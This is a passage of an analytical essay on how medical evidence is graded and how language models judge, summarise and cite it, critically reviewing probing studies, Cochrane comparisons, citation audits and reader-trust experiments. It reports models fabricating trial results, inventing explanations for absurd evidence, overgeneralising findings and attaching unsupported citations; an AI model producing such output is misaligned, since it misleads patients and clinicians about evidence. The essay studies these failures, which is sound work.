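The best-known system is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Reviewers collect the studies on a question and rate how certain they are about the size of an effect. Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, start with a high rating and other studies start lower, according to *Impact of clinical decision support systems (cdss) on clinical outcomes* (2025). Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are prone to bias, contradict one another, are too small for a precise estimate, or concern different patients or treatments from those in the question. They also lower it if unfavourable results probably went unpublished.

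The table's definitions of each level come from *Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, and GRADE's standard wording for results comes from *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*. Both are reviews of medical research.

| Certainty | The true effect… | Standard wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | lies close to the estimate | "reduces the risk" |
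| Moderate | is likely to be close, but may be substantially different | "probably reduces the risk" |
| Low | may be substantially different | "may reduce the risk" |
| Very low | is likely to be substantially different | effects are "very uncertain" |

"Probably" has a fixed meaning in GRADE, unlike in the chatbot replies that Liu and Cohan studied. A summary that changes "may reduce" to "reduces" overstates the evidence even if the treatment works.

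The certainty grade is also separate from the size of the effect. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of a review of cholera vaccines by Cochrane, a non-profit that summarises medical evidence. Two doses of one vaccine reduced cases by 37 per cent after one year, with high certainty, and by 64 per cent after two years, with only moderate certainty.

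The US Preventive Services Task Force grades screening and other preventive services by letter. It recommends services graded A or B, leaves those graded C to individual judgement, advises against those graded D, and gives an I when the evidence is insufficient. The letters reflect how much good a service does as well as how strong the evidence is. A service gets a D when the Task Force is at least moderately certain that it has no overall benefit, so a D does not mean that the evidence is weak.

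A claim can have good support and still be false. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, gives an example from suicide prevention. The World Health Organization recommended locked boxes for storing pesticides in farming areas, and restricting access to pesticides had already reduced suicides in some Asian countries. A trial in rural Sri Lanka then compared 27,091 households that had boxes with 26,291 that did not. The rate of pesticide self-poisoning was 293 per 100,000 with boxes and 318 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before the trial, someone who recommended the boxes had good reasons to believe that they reduced self-poisoning, but that belief was apparently false.

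A weakly supported claim can still be true. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine Learning-Enhanced Methods for Pulmonary Hypertension* reports only low and very low certainty in its results, but notes that this does not make them incorrect. A true claim that rests on one small study resembles Plato's true opinion, because it does not yet have the support it needs to count as knowledge.

### Reading the grade and asking for it

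Tayebi Arasteh collected 45,134 medical claims from six public sources and put 20,611 of them on a four-level scale of evidence strength, from high to very low. The experiment used 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including general models, models with extra training on medical text, and four reasoning models.

For each claim, Tayebi Arasteh recorded the model's internal activity at the last token as a long list of numbers. A probe scored each of the four grades with a weighted sum of these numbers, then used the softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. Training adjusted only the probe's weights to fit the grades of 14,425 claims. The results come from 3,093 other claims. In a separate test, Tayebi Arasteh asked the model to state in words which of the four grades matched the strength of the evidence for each of these claims, with either no examples or eight in the prompt.

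The probe recovered some information about the grade from every model. Its AUROC, averaged over the four grades (each compared with the other three), had a median of 71.8 per cent and ranged from 69.5 to 75.7. But the models' stated grades were right only about 22 per cent of the time, with or without examples in the prompt, while random guessing would give 25 per cent. On average, the stated grades were less accurate than the probe's, by 25 percentage points without examples and 27 points with them. The table shows six of the models, with stated grades from the prompt without examples.

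| Model | Probe's AUROC | Probe's grades right | Stated grades right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.7% | 53.7% | no usable answers |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.5% | 46.9% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.7% | 49.1% | 17.3% |
| Meditron-7B (medical) | 71.9% | 47.6% | 38.8% |
| Med42-70B (medical) | 72.8% | 46.8% | 11.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 69.9% | 45.8% | 12.5% |

The probe worked best on the smallest model. Within the Qwen3 family, its AUROC fell to 70.4 at 14 billion parameters and recovered slightly at 32 billion. It was about 2 points lower on the reasoning models than on the others, and medical training made no reliable difference. If the probe were detecting an understanding of medical evidence, we would expect it to do better on larger models, reasoning models and medically trained models. But a larger model's activity consists of more numbers, so the probe had more to fit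 with the same 14,425 claims, which may explain some of the decline.

The accuracy comparison is less impressive than it looks. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 are graded "low", so a program that always answered "low" would be right 48.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the typical probe. When measuring the gap without examples, Tayebi Arasteh left out six models because they mostly repeated one grade or did not answer in the required format. He argues that this makes the estimate conservative, but that doesn't follow, since a model that mostly repeated "low" could have matched or beaten its probe.

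Correlations are better evidence, because a program cannot improve them by repeating the most common grade. The probe's scores ordered the claims to some extent, with a median rank correlation of 0.34 with the true grades. The grades that the models stated hardly did, with a median of −0.03 without examples and 0.08 with eight examples.

### Does the model know the grade?

Tayebi Arasteh's own checks count against the conclusion that the models know how strong the evidence is and fail to say so. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim reached an AUROC of 78.9 per cent, higher than the probe on any of the 22 models. Such a classifier can learn which words tend to appear in claims with low grades without knowing how good the medical evidence is.

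Adding the models' activity to the word-based score did not improve the result for any model. It lowered the AUROC by 5.6 points on average, probably because the combined classifier fitted accidental patterns in thousands of extra numbers. The activity may therefore contain a little more information than this test could detect. The probe also did better than a classifier based on the claim's length, hedging words and word frequency, so its performance did not come from those features alone.

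The signal also failed to carry over from one grading system to another. The graded claims came from four sources with three grading systems:

| Source of graded claims | High | Moderate | Low | Very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of randomised trials | 0 | 4,970 | 9,945 | 4,955 |
| Practices that a later trial overturned | 395 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force | 106 | 68 | 50 | 0 |
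| US Preventive Services Task Force | 12 | 35 | 7 | 68 |

When Tayebi Arasteh trained the probe on two of the grading systems and tested it on the third, its AUROC fell to 52 per cent, which is about chance. On medical topics left out of training, the median AUROC was 58 per cent, with a range from 39 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. The highest values were for topics whose claims came from one source, so the probe could get the grade right by recognising the source.

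The probe may also have scored higher in the main result by recognising where claims came from. All the "high" claims come from outside Trialstreamer, and most describe overturned practices in long paragraphs, with a median of 130 words, compared with 22 for Trialstreamer's claims. If the probe identified the "high" claims perfectly, its average AUROC on the other three grades would be only (4 × 71.8 − 100)/3, or about 62 per cent. Within a single source, its average was about 60 per cent.

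The grades are also a problem. About 96 per cent of them come from Trialstreamer, where a program estimates how likely each trial is to have a low risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by this estimate and called the top quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low". Reviewers using GRADE instead rate all the studies on a question together, and bias is only one of the problems they consider. The US Preventive Services Task Force's letter grades also fit the scale badly, because a D counts as "very low" even when the panel is quite sure that the service does not help, though this affects few claims.

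This makes the low accuracy of the stated grades much less surprising. One "very low" claim is roughly that polished surfaces were rougher than glazed ones, but not significantly so. That sentence does not show which quarter of the ranking the trial belongs to, so an expert who saw nothing else might also do no better than chance. The probe could learn the ranking from 14,425 examples, while the models saw at most eight. Tayebi Arasteh accepts that better prompts or a little training might narrow the gap.

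A probe shows that a classifier can extract information from a network's activity. To say that the model knows something, we would also want the probe to work on differently worded claims from new sources, and evidence that the model uses the information. Tayebi Arasteh tested for such use by pushing the activity of six models in the direction that the probe associated with stronger evidence. This changed the models' stated certainty no more than a push in a random direction did. By contrast, boosting Qwen3-4B's uncertainty features changed its answers about the hidden pencil, which is much better evidence that the model uses those features.

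Wording can also tell anyone only so much about the strength of the evidence, which depends on the studies that exist at a given time, and a claim rarely describes those studies. The sentence "Locked boxes reduce pesticide self-poisoning" was the same before and after the Sri Lankan trial, although the trial changed the evidence for it.

### What the probe can still do

The probe for evidence strength does not seem to be detecting truth instead. In the original collection, the direction in a model's activity that tracked evidence strength also predicted whether claims were true, with an AUROC of 84 per cent, because evidence grade and truth are correlated in the sources. When Tayebi Arasteh built a set with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade, the AUROC fell to 50 per cent, which is chance level.

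Two problems weaken this result. First, the balanced set had enough claims only for the grades "low" and "high". Nearly all the "low" claims came from one source and all the "high" claims from others, so the direction may have separated the claims by source rather than by strength of evidence. Second, some of the truth labels are doubtful. For example, the entry on pesticide boxes is labelled as a false claim with strong support, but its text correctly reports that the boxes did not work in the Sri Lankan trial.

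A simpler probe, which separated the two lower grades from the two higher ones with a median AUROC of 69.2 per cent, could help people decide which claims to check first. But 73 per cent of the test claims were in the lower group, so flagging every claim would have been more accurate than using the probe, whose median accuracy was 70.6 per cent. According to Tayebi Arasteh, a plain text classifier does about as well, so a hospital would not need access to a model's internal activity. However, the hospital would need new training data for each new kind of source, and no clinicians have yet tried the method.

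### Models that can read the trials

Giving a model the studies is a fairer test of whether it can judge evidence. Polzak and colleagues gave 24 models 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews, along with the abstracts or full texts of the studies behind each conclusion. One question was whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than medication does. The models had to answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

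The two leading models, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1, matched the reviews on 62 and 60 per cent of the questions. Models did better when reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. They did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to give a more definite answer that seemed plausible. Telling them to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not remove this pattern.

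Polzak and colleagues conclude that models, unlike human experts, lack scepticism towards weak studies. The models' reluctance to answer "uncertain effect" supports this, but weak evidence also makes a question harder for anyone, and the experts could not be wrong because their own reviews supplied the answer key. Another result is partly circular because the researchers used DeepSeek V3 both to answer the questions and to decide whether each study agreed with the review. The model was right 92 per cent of the time when every study agreed and 41 per cent when none did. For a question with only one study, "agreement" means that DeepSeek V3 had already answered correctly from that study.

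Several other tests cover one part of grading, the risk of bias in a trial. An early test, *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, found only slight to fair agreement with Cochrane's reviewers. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, models matched Cochrane's overall ratings for 57.5 per cent of trials on one version of the rating and 70 per cent on another. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* reports agreement above chance but below the roughly 80 per cent agreement among the most consistent human reviewers. Models that can read a trial therefore seem able to judge some of its weaknesses, an ability that a test on isolated claims cannot measure.

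Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that the experts' agreement on multiple-choice questions was only 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When experts disagree this much, a model can match them without being especially good. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system for writing clinical guidelines in which two AI agents grade the evidence separately and a human expert settles any disagreements. This is a sensible use of experts' time, but it will miss any mistake that both agents make.

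The tests against Cochrane's conclusions and ratings used models from 2025 or earlier, so the leading commercial models of late 2026 may do better.

### Trials of toasters and nerve agents

A well-designed study can also deserve doubt because its result conflicts with what we already know. Bayes's rule states how to combine the two:

odds after the study = odds before the study × likelihood ratio,

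where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the odds that a nerve agent helps people with lung disease are one to a million, and a trial's favourable result is 1,000 times as probable if it does help. The odds are then still only one to a thousand, and the reader should conclude that something is wrong with the report. Background knowledge plays the same part here as the old coin tosses did in the previous section, limiting how far new evidence should move a prediction.

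Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested whether models do this. They took 203 of Polzak and colleagues' questions and replaced the real treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug such as mustard gas or heroin. They gave the resulting 809 questions to nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

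Given the altered reports, the models mostly answered as if the treatment were real. Their answers matched the original Cochrane conclusion about as often when a poison or a household object replaced the treatment. In one subset of the cases, 40 to 60 per cent of answers matched and 20 to 40 per cent were "uncertain". The remaining answers did not necessarily reject the treatment, since models often miss Cochrane's conclusion even for real treatments. Mo and colleagues had another model check 1,600 replies and looked through 100 themselves, and found no refusals.

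Following the reports is reasonable for the made-up words, because a new drug also has an unfamiliar name. The other answers are also defensible. The question is about what the studies found, and a student taking a reading test would answer from the text even if it mentioned bowling balls. A model that ignored every document it disagreed with would also be useless for learning about new research. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that users usually want faithfulness to the documents and that it is unclear where the limit should be.

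But this defence does not explain the results with a different prompt, with instructions to question whether the evidence was plausible and lean towards "uncertain" if it was not. Replacing the real treatment still raised the rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. A good reply could also have reported what was in the text and added that it must contain a mistake, but such explicit warnings almost disappeared when the models had the trial reports. When the replacement was a poison or an illegal drug, up to 80 per cent of replies gave no sign that anything was wrong. Some replies invented an explanation instead, including one which suggested that "SIM card" might refer to a flat, possibly absorbable material.

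The models' answers reflected some of the relevant knowledge, because they were "uncertain" more often when the question came without the trial reports. Even then, the answers did not reflect that knowledge reliably. When GPT-5-mini was asked about sarin for patients with breathing problems and given no studies, it answered, with no trial results to base this on, that both groups of patients had improved and that sarin was no better than the comparison treatment.

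To study Qwen2.5-7B's internal processing, Mo and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish everyday objects from medical treatments and applied it to the word "toaster". After about six mentions in an altered trial report, the probe classified the toaster as a treatment. This did not happen when the researchers inserted the word at random places in other medical text. They conclude that the evidence overwrites the model's knowledge of toasters. But the altered report also uses "toaster" where a treatment would normally appear, and the random text mostly does not. The probe may have detected this placement while the model's knowledge of toasters stayed intact. The study also followed only one word in one model.

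The same problem arises in retrieval systems when a search returns a false or corrupted report. Mo and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate a warning about implausible or dangerous evidence, which they added to the prompts of two small models. The models' reasoning showed more awareness of the problem, and they answered "uncertain" slightly more often, but they still tended to accept the evidence.

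## Summaries and citations: claims broader than their sources

When a model summarises or cites a document, a reader can check the model's claims against that document line by line. This tests only whether the document supports the claims, not whether the document is right or its evidence is strong. A summary can fail this test without inventing anything if it leaves out the conditions under which a finding held.

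### How a finding becomes a general claim

A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg was better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, summarised this as "dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, give this as an example of overgeneralisation. The summary changed the finding in four ways:

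- "Was better" became "is effective", so a report about the people in one trial became a statement about the drug.
- The dose and the 26 weeks disappeared, and the claim now seems to cover other doses and years of treatment.
- The placebo disappeared, so a reader could think the drug had beaten existing treatments.
- "Safe" appeared, although the trial's concluding sentence did not mention safety.

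To count such changes in thousands of texts, the researchers used a simpler rule. They classed a text as "generalized" if it stated its results as a generic (a claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"), in the present tense, or as a recommendation. All other texts were "restricted". Two researchers coded the texts, and a third, who did not know which ones came from models, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed.

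The study used 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The table shows the percentage of summaries of the 100 medical abstracts that made a broad claim. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves made such a claim. The second request included an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

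| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. These figures are the percentages in the table minus the 20 per cent of abstracts that already made a broad claim, so they understate how often a model broadened an abstract without one. When told to avoid inaccuracies, LLaMA 3.3 added a broad claim in its summaries of 73 of the 80 abstracts that had none.

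Asking for accuracy multiplied the odds of a broad claim by about 1.9 overall, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an analogy with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test it. The request may simply have produced longer summaries, which had more room for a broad claim, and one such claim was enough to change a summary's class. They also tried only one wording, so a more specific instruction, such as "keep the dose, the duration and the past tense", might work better.

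The newer models from OpenAI and Meta mostly did worse than the older ones. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, at 41 per cent with the plain request. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40 per cent almost matches ChatGPT-4.5's figure, and Claude 2 had scored 19 per cent. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on 2026 models, so it is unclear whether the trend continued.

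### How much of this is a change of tense?

In another of the study's examples, an abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. This counts as an overgeneralisation, like the dulaglutide summary. Most readers would probably take both sentences about coffee as reporting what one study found, especially since the model's began with "The results suggest".

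Summaries that changed only the tense may make up much of the total. In Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown for four older models, the number of summaries that became "generalized" equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present, for every model and request. Many of these summaries also changed in other ways, most often by turning a quantified result into a generic claim. But the headline rates do not distinguish a summary that only changed "did" to "does" from one that also dropped the dose and added "safe".

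The original abstracts also show how much the breadth of a claim depends on convention. Of the 100 from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, 88 already contained a broad claim. Leading medical journals prefer the past tense for results, with good reason, since a doctor may act on the sentence. A model that summarises their abstracts in ordinary scientific English will therefore score badly. Still, Peters and Chin-Yee measured how far the summaries departed from the wording of the originals, and state that they did not assess whether the evidence warranted the broader claims.

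### People exaggerate too

All summaries leave out qualifications, and earlier studies that Peters and Chin-Yee cite found that scientists and science reporters, including the writers of press releases, often exaggerate. The models may only be reproducing a human habit. To compare the two, the researchers used *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts had summarised all 100 of the full articles for other doctors. The odds of containing a broad claim were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts' (95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

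The study's abstract describes the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 30 per cent of the experts' summaries contained a broad claim, their odds would be 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08 for the models' summaries, so 68 per cent of them would contain one, a little more than twice the experts' share.

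The comparison answers the first half of the defence fairly well. The experts also had to leave things out, but their summaries were not reliably broader than the articles, although the estimate is imprecise and their odds of a broad claim could have been up to about 2.4 times those of the articles. The comparison barely addresses the second half, because *Journal Watch* is a demanding standard. Its writers are specialists with no product to promote, while a university press office has reasons to make research sound important. The study did not compare the models with press releases or tell the models to write for doctors. It also tested only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek on the full articles, so the figure of 4.85 excludes the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts.

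### What an audit of citations checks

When a chatbot answers a question and adds links, the reader has to check whether each link supports the sentence next to it. Suppose a chatbot writes that dulaglutide is safe for teenagers to take for ten years, and cites a real trial of the drug in teenagers. The trial lasted 26 weeks, so it cannot support a claim about ten years of use.

Auditors have automated these checks. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a long report with citations. Their program splits each report into sentences, pairs each sentence with its citation, downloads the cited page and records whether the link works. A language model then judges whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supports the sentence's specific facts. The table shows five of the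 14 models they tested.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Onweller and colleagues call the last measure factual accuracy, but it checks claims only against the cited page, so a true claim fails if the page does not contain it. Some failures may come from the pairing rule, which applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not intended to cover. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial share of chatbots' claims had support in a different page cited in the same answer, and others in search results that the answer never cited. A strict audit would fail all of these claims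 even though supporting evidence was available.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. The researchers think the models mix up facts when combining many pages. A report written after two calls may also make fewer and simpler claims, which are easier to support.

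### Medical answers

SourceCheckup, by Wu and colleagues (2025), was an early audit of this kind. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), SourceCheckup found that the cited sources did not fully support between 50 and 90 per cent of medical responses from seven models. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements lacked support. The figures for whole responses are higher because a response fails if even one statement is unsupported. If a response makes five statements, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of being supported, all five will be supported only about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵).

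Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above the search results (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7 per cent of the statements with citations. This estimate corrects for an automatic judge that was too strict. The judge disagreed with human coders on 19 of 100 sampled statements, and in 16 of those the humans had found support that it missed. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

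One question came from a parent whose child had bumped their head. The overview's advice was to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that instruction. Even if the advice were sound, those pages gave the parent no reason to follow it. Overviews for high-risk questions were also more likely to have no citations at all (17.6 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent for low-risk questions).

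Agnoli and colleagues also scored the overviews with criteria written by physicians, and found no relation between an overview's accuracy and how well its citations supported it. This fits the distinction between true opinion and knowledge, since a model can get an answer right from its training and cite a page that doesn't contain it. But a language model did the scoring, and errors in both measurements would hide a weak relation, so the result does not show that citation support is useless for finding accurate answers.

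Readers also need to check whether a source that supports a claim is good enough for their purpose, a question that *When fluency outpaces provenance* raises. The overviews cited fewer than half of the top five ordinary search results for the same questions and relied more on commercial health publishers. A sentence can match its cited page exactly even when the page relies on evidence that reviewers would grade as very low.

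### Quotations that leave something out

A link to a long guideline is of little use to a busy doctor, who still has to find the relevant line. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, therefore asked 14 models to attach a short word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. The models answered 222 questions from American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and all received the same extracts for each question. A program checked whether the quotations were exact, and a language model judged whether they supported every detail of the claim.

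The last column of the table shows the result after the researchers searched the same extracts for better quotations.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | After a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
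| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

Claude Opus 5's 37 per cent was mostly the result of quoting too little. Almost all its quotations supported at least part of the claim, and the extracts contained full support for 85 per cent of its claims. If a claim names a drug, a dose and a group of patients, a quotation that mentions only the drug leaves the doctor to look up the rest. The instruction to keep quotations short probably contributed. The more serious failures are the remaining 15 per cent of claims, for which the search found no full support.

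*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that citations in generated reports signal plausibility rather than link claims to evidence, because the systems retrieve text by similarity and not by logical support. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that retrieval is only part of the problem. Given identical extracts, GPT-5 mini supported three times as many claims as Claude Haiku 4.5, so much also depends on how a model uses the text.

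### Where research agents lose the evidence

A source may match a claim without being the reason the model made it. Like Ingrid, who had good evidence about the neighbourhood but relied on the black cat, a model could write a sentence from memory and find a page for it afterwards. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes a 2026 experiment by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside one model and found that its choice to cite a passage can fail to match whether it drew the statement from that passage.

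Research agents make it easier to trace a claim to its source, because they pass written notes between components. In a typical system, one agent summarises web pages, a second combines the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three such open-source systems. The cited sources supported 58.7 per cent of the sentences that needed a citation in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 per cent in MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent in TrajectoryKit.

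The low scores have different causes. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, often attached invented statistics to real sources. MS-Agent's final reports mostly kept to the agents' notes, but sometimes cited the notes instead of the web pages behind them. Those claims may have had good support, but the reader cannot trace it. In AI-Q, about 31 per cent of the errors in the final reports were unsupported content and the rest were missing or incomplete citations.

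Agents that condensed one page at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15 per cent of the outputs tested, compared with 62 per cent when AI-Q condensed all the results of a search together. The agents also ran on different models, so the number of pages is not the only possible cause, but the pattern fits the decline that Onweller and colleagues saw with more searching.

Other audits also find that citations to real papers often don't fully support the claims they are attached to. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) reports citation accuracy of 40 to 80 per cent across AI search engines and research agents. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested agents on unsolved biomedical questions. Of the 4,649 citations to existing papers, 37 per cent supported the claim, 47 per cent supported part of it and 16 per cent pointed to the wrong paper. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support in the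 body of a paper.

Human authors also make mistakes. Reviews quoted in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, so it is unfair to expect a model to make none. But the figure is hard to compare with the audits, because it is unclear how many of these errors were misprints and how many misreported a finding.

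Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes for AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the combined notes, and the other instructed it not to use information without a citation. On a set of 50 questions, each raised the share of supported sentences from about 65 to 70 per cent. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Even if it is real, the cited sources still don't support about 30 per cent of the sentences.

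## Readers: how fluent answers are taken for supported ones

Most readers don't check every citation, so they often judge an answer by its text alone. Such judgements are affected by processing fluency, which is how easy information is to take in. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), the psychologists Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, and the others at about chance level. Repeating a statement also makes it easier to process and more believable, and the evidence for this effect is stronger than the evidence for print colour.

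People may treat ease of reading as a sign of truth because it has usually been a reliable one. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Unkelbach trained participants on statements of which the easy-to-read ones were mostly false. Afterwards, they tended to judge new statements false when these were easy to read. So people can learn to treat the same ease as a warning.

### When fluency stops being a sign of knowledge

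In conversation, smooth speech is a reasonable sign that someone knows a subject. According to research reviewed in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), people reveal their confidence through the speed of their answers, their movements and their tone of voice, and groups make better decisions than individuals only when their members share how confident they are.

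Bayes's rule shows why fluency loses its value as a sign of a correct answer when the speaker is a chatbot. Suppose a friend gets half of a set of questions right, and answers smoothly on 90 per cent of those she gets right and 30 per cent of those she gets wrong. She is three times as likely to answer smoothly when she is right as when she is wrong, so a smooth answer should raise our confidence from 50 to 75 per cent. Now suppose a chatbot also gets half the questions right, but answers smoothly 99 per cent of the time whether it is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1, so our confidence should stay at 50 per cent. Someone who trusts the chatbot's smooth answers as much as the friend's will be too confident by 25 percentage points.

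Fluency may help readers tell a good model from a very poor one, since a program that can't write a clear sentence probably gets many facts wrong too. But it doesn't help them pick out the wrong answers from a model that always writes well.

### How confident a machine seems

Readers also have expectations about machines. Colombatto and Fleming ran seven experiments. In most of them, participants watched an agent make choices and rated how confident it seemed, from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the agent had to find a faint striped pattern in one of two patches of visual noise. The researchers described the agent as a person in some blocks and as a robot in others, but they generated both agents' choices and response times in the same way, from records of earlier human participants.

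The 113 participants gave higher ratings when the agent answered quickly and when it was right. They also rated the robot as more confident than the person, and speed affected their ratings of the robot more. Speed is a poor cue for judging chatbots because it depends partly on how busy their servers are. The table shows the average ratings in five of the experiments.

| Task | AI system | Person |
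|---|---|---|
| Finding a pattern, with human response times | 54 | 46 |
| Finding a pattern, with fast and regular response times | 64 | 52 |
| The same, with the AI called an algorithm and not a robot | 57 | 48 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | 63 | 59 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | 70 | 70 |

The difference disappeared for emotions, perhaps because people don't expect machines to be good at recognising them. Colombatto and Fleming tested whether such expectations matter by first showing participants one algorithm that was right 79 per cent of the time and another right 54 per cent. Both were then right equally often, but participants still rated the first as more confident (59 versus 55).

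These expectations also affected what people did. In another experiment, participants could change their choice after seeing advice from a person or an algorithm. When the advice contradicted their choice, their odds of switching were about four times as high if it came from the algorithm, although the researchers set both advisers' accuracy in the same way.

The agents in these experiments made simple choices and wrote no text, so the results do not show how people react to a chatbot's prose. In the first experiment, the difference between robot and person shrank as participants watched more choices, which suggests that experience can partly correct it.

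### What readers can tell from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants to read a question with a model-written answer and explanation, then estimate the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 participants each judged 40 answers without seeing the model's internal confidence, which the researchers read from its token probabilities.

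The table compares the two kinds of confidence. The columns for matched wording come from a second experiment, in which the explanations expressed different levels of certainty.

| | Calibration error: model | Readers | Readers, matched wording | AUROC: model | Readers | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 75% | 60% | 65% |
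| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 78% | 59% | 69% |

With ordinary explanations, readers separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The models' internal confidence separated them much better, but the explanations did not convey it. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the others.

The experiment is weaker evidence that people overrate chatbots in general, because Steyvers and colleagues chose many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini answered 85 per cent of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63 per cent of those that readers saw, so a reader who knew its usual accuracy would have been too confident. Even so, readers' calibration error for this model was only slightly higher than the model's own. The difference in discrimination matters more, because it was large for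 all three models and knowing a model's usual accuracy would not remove it.

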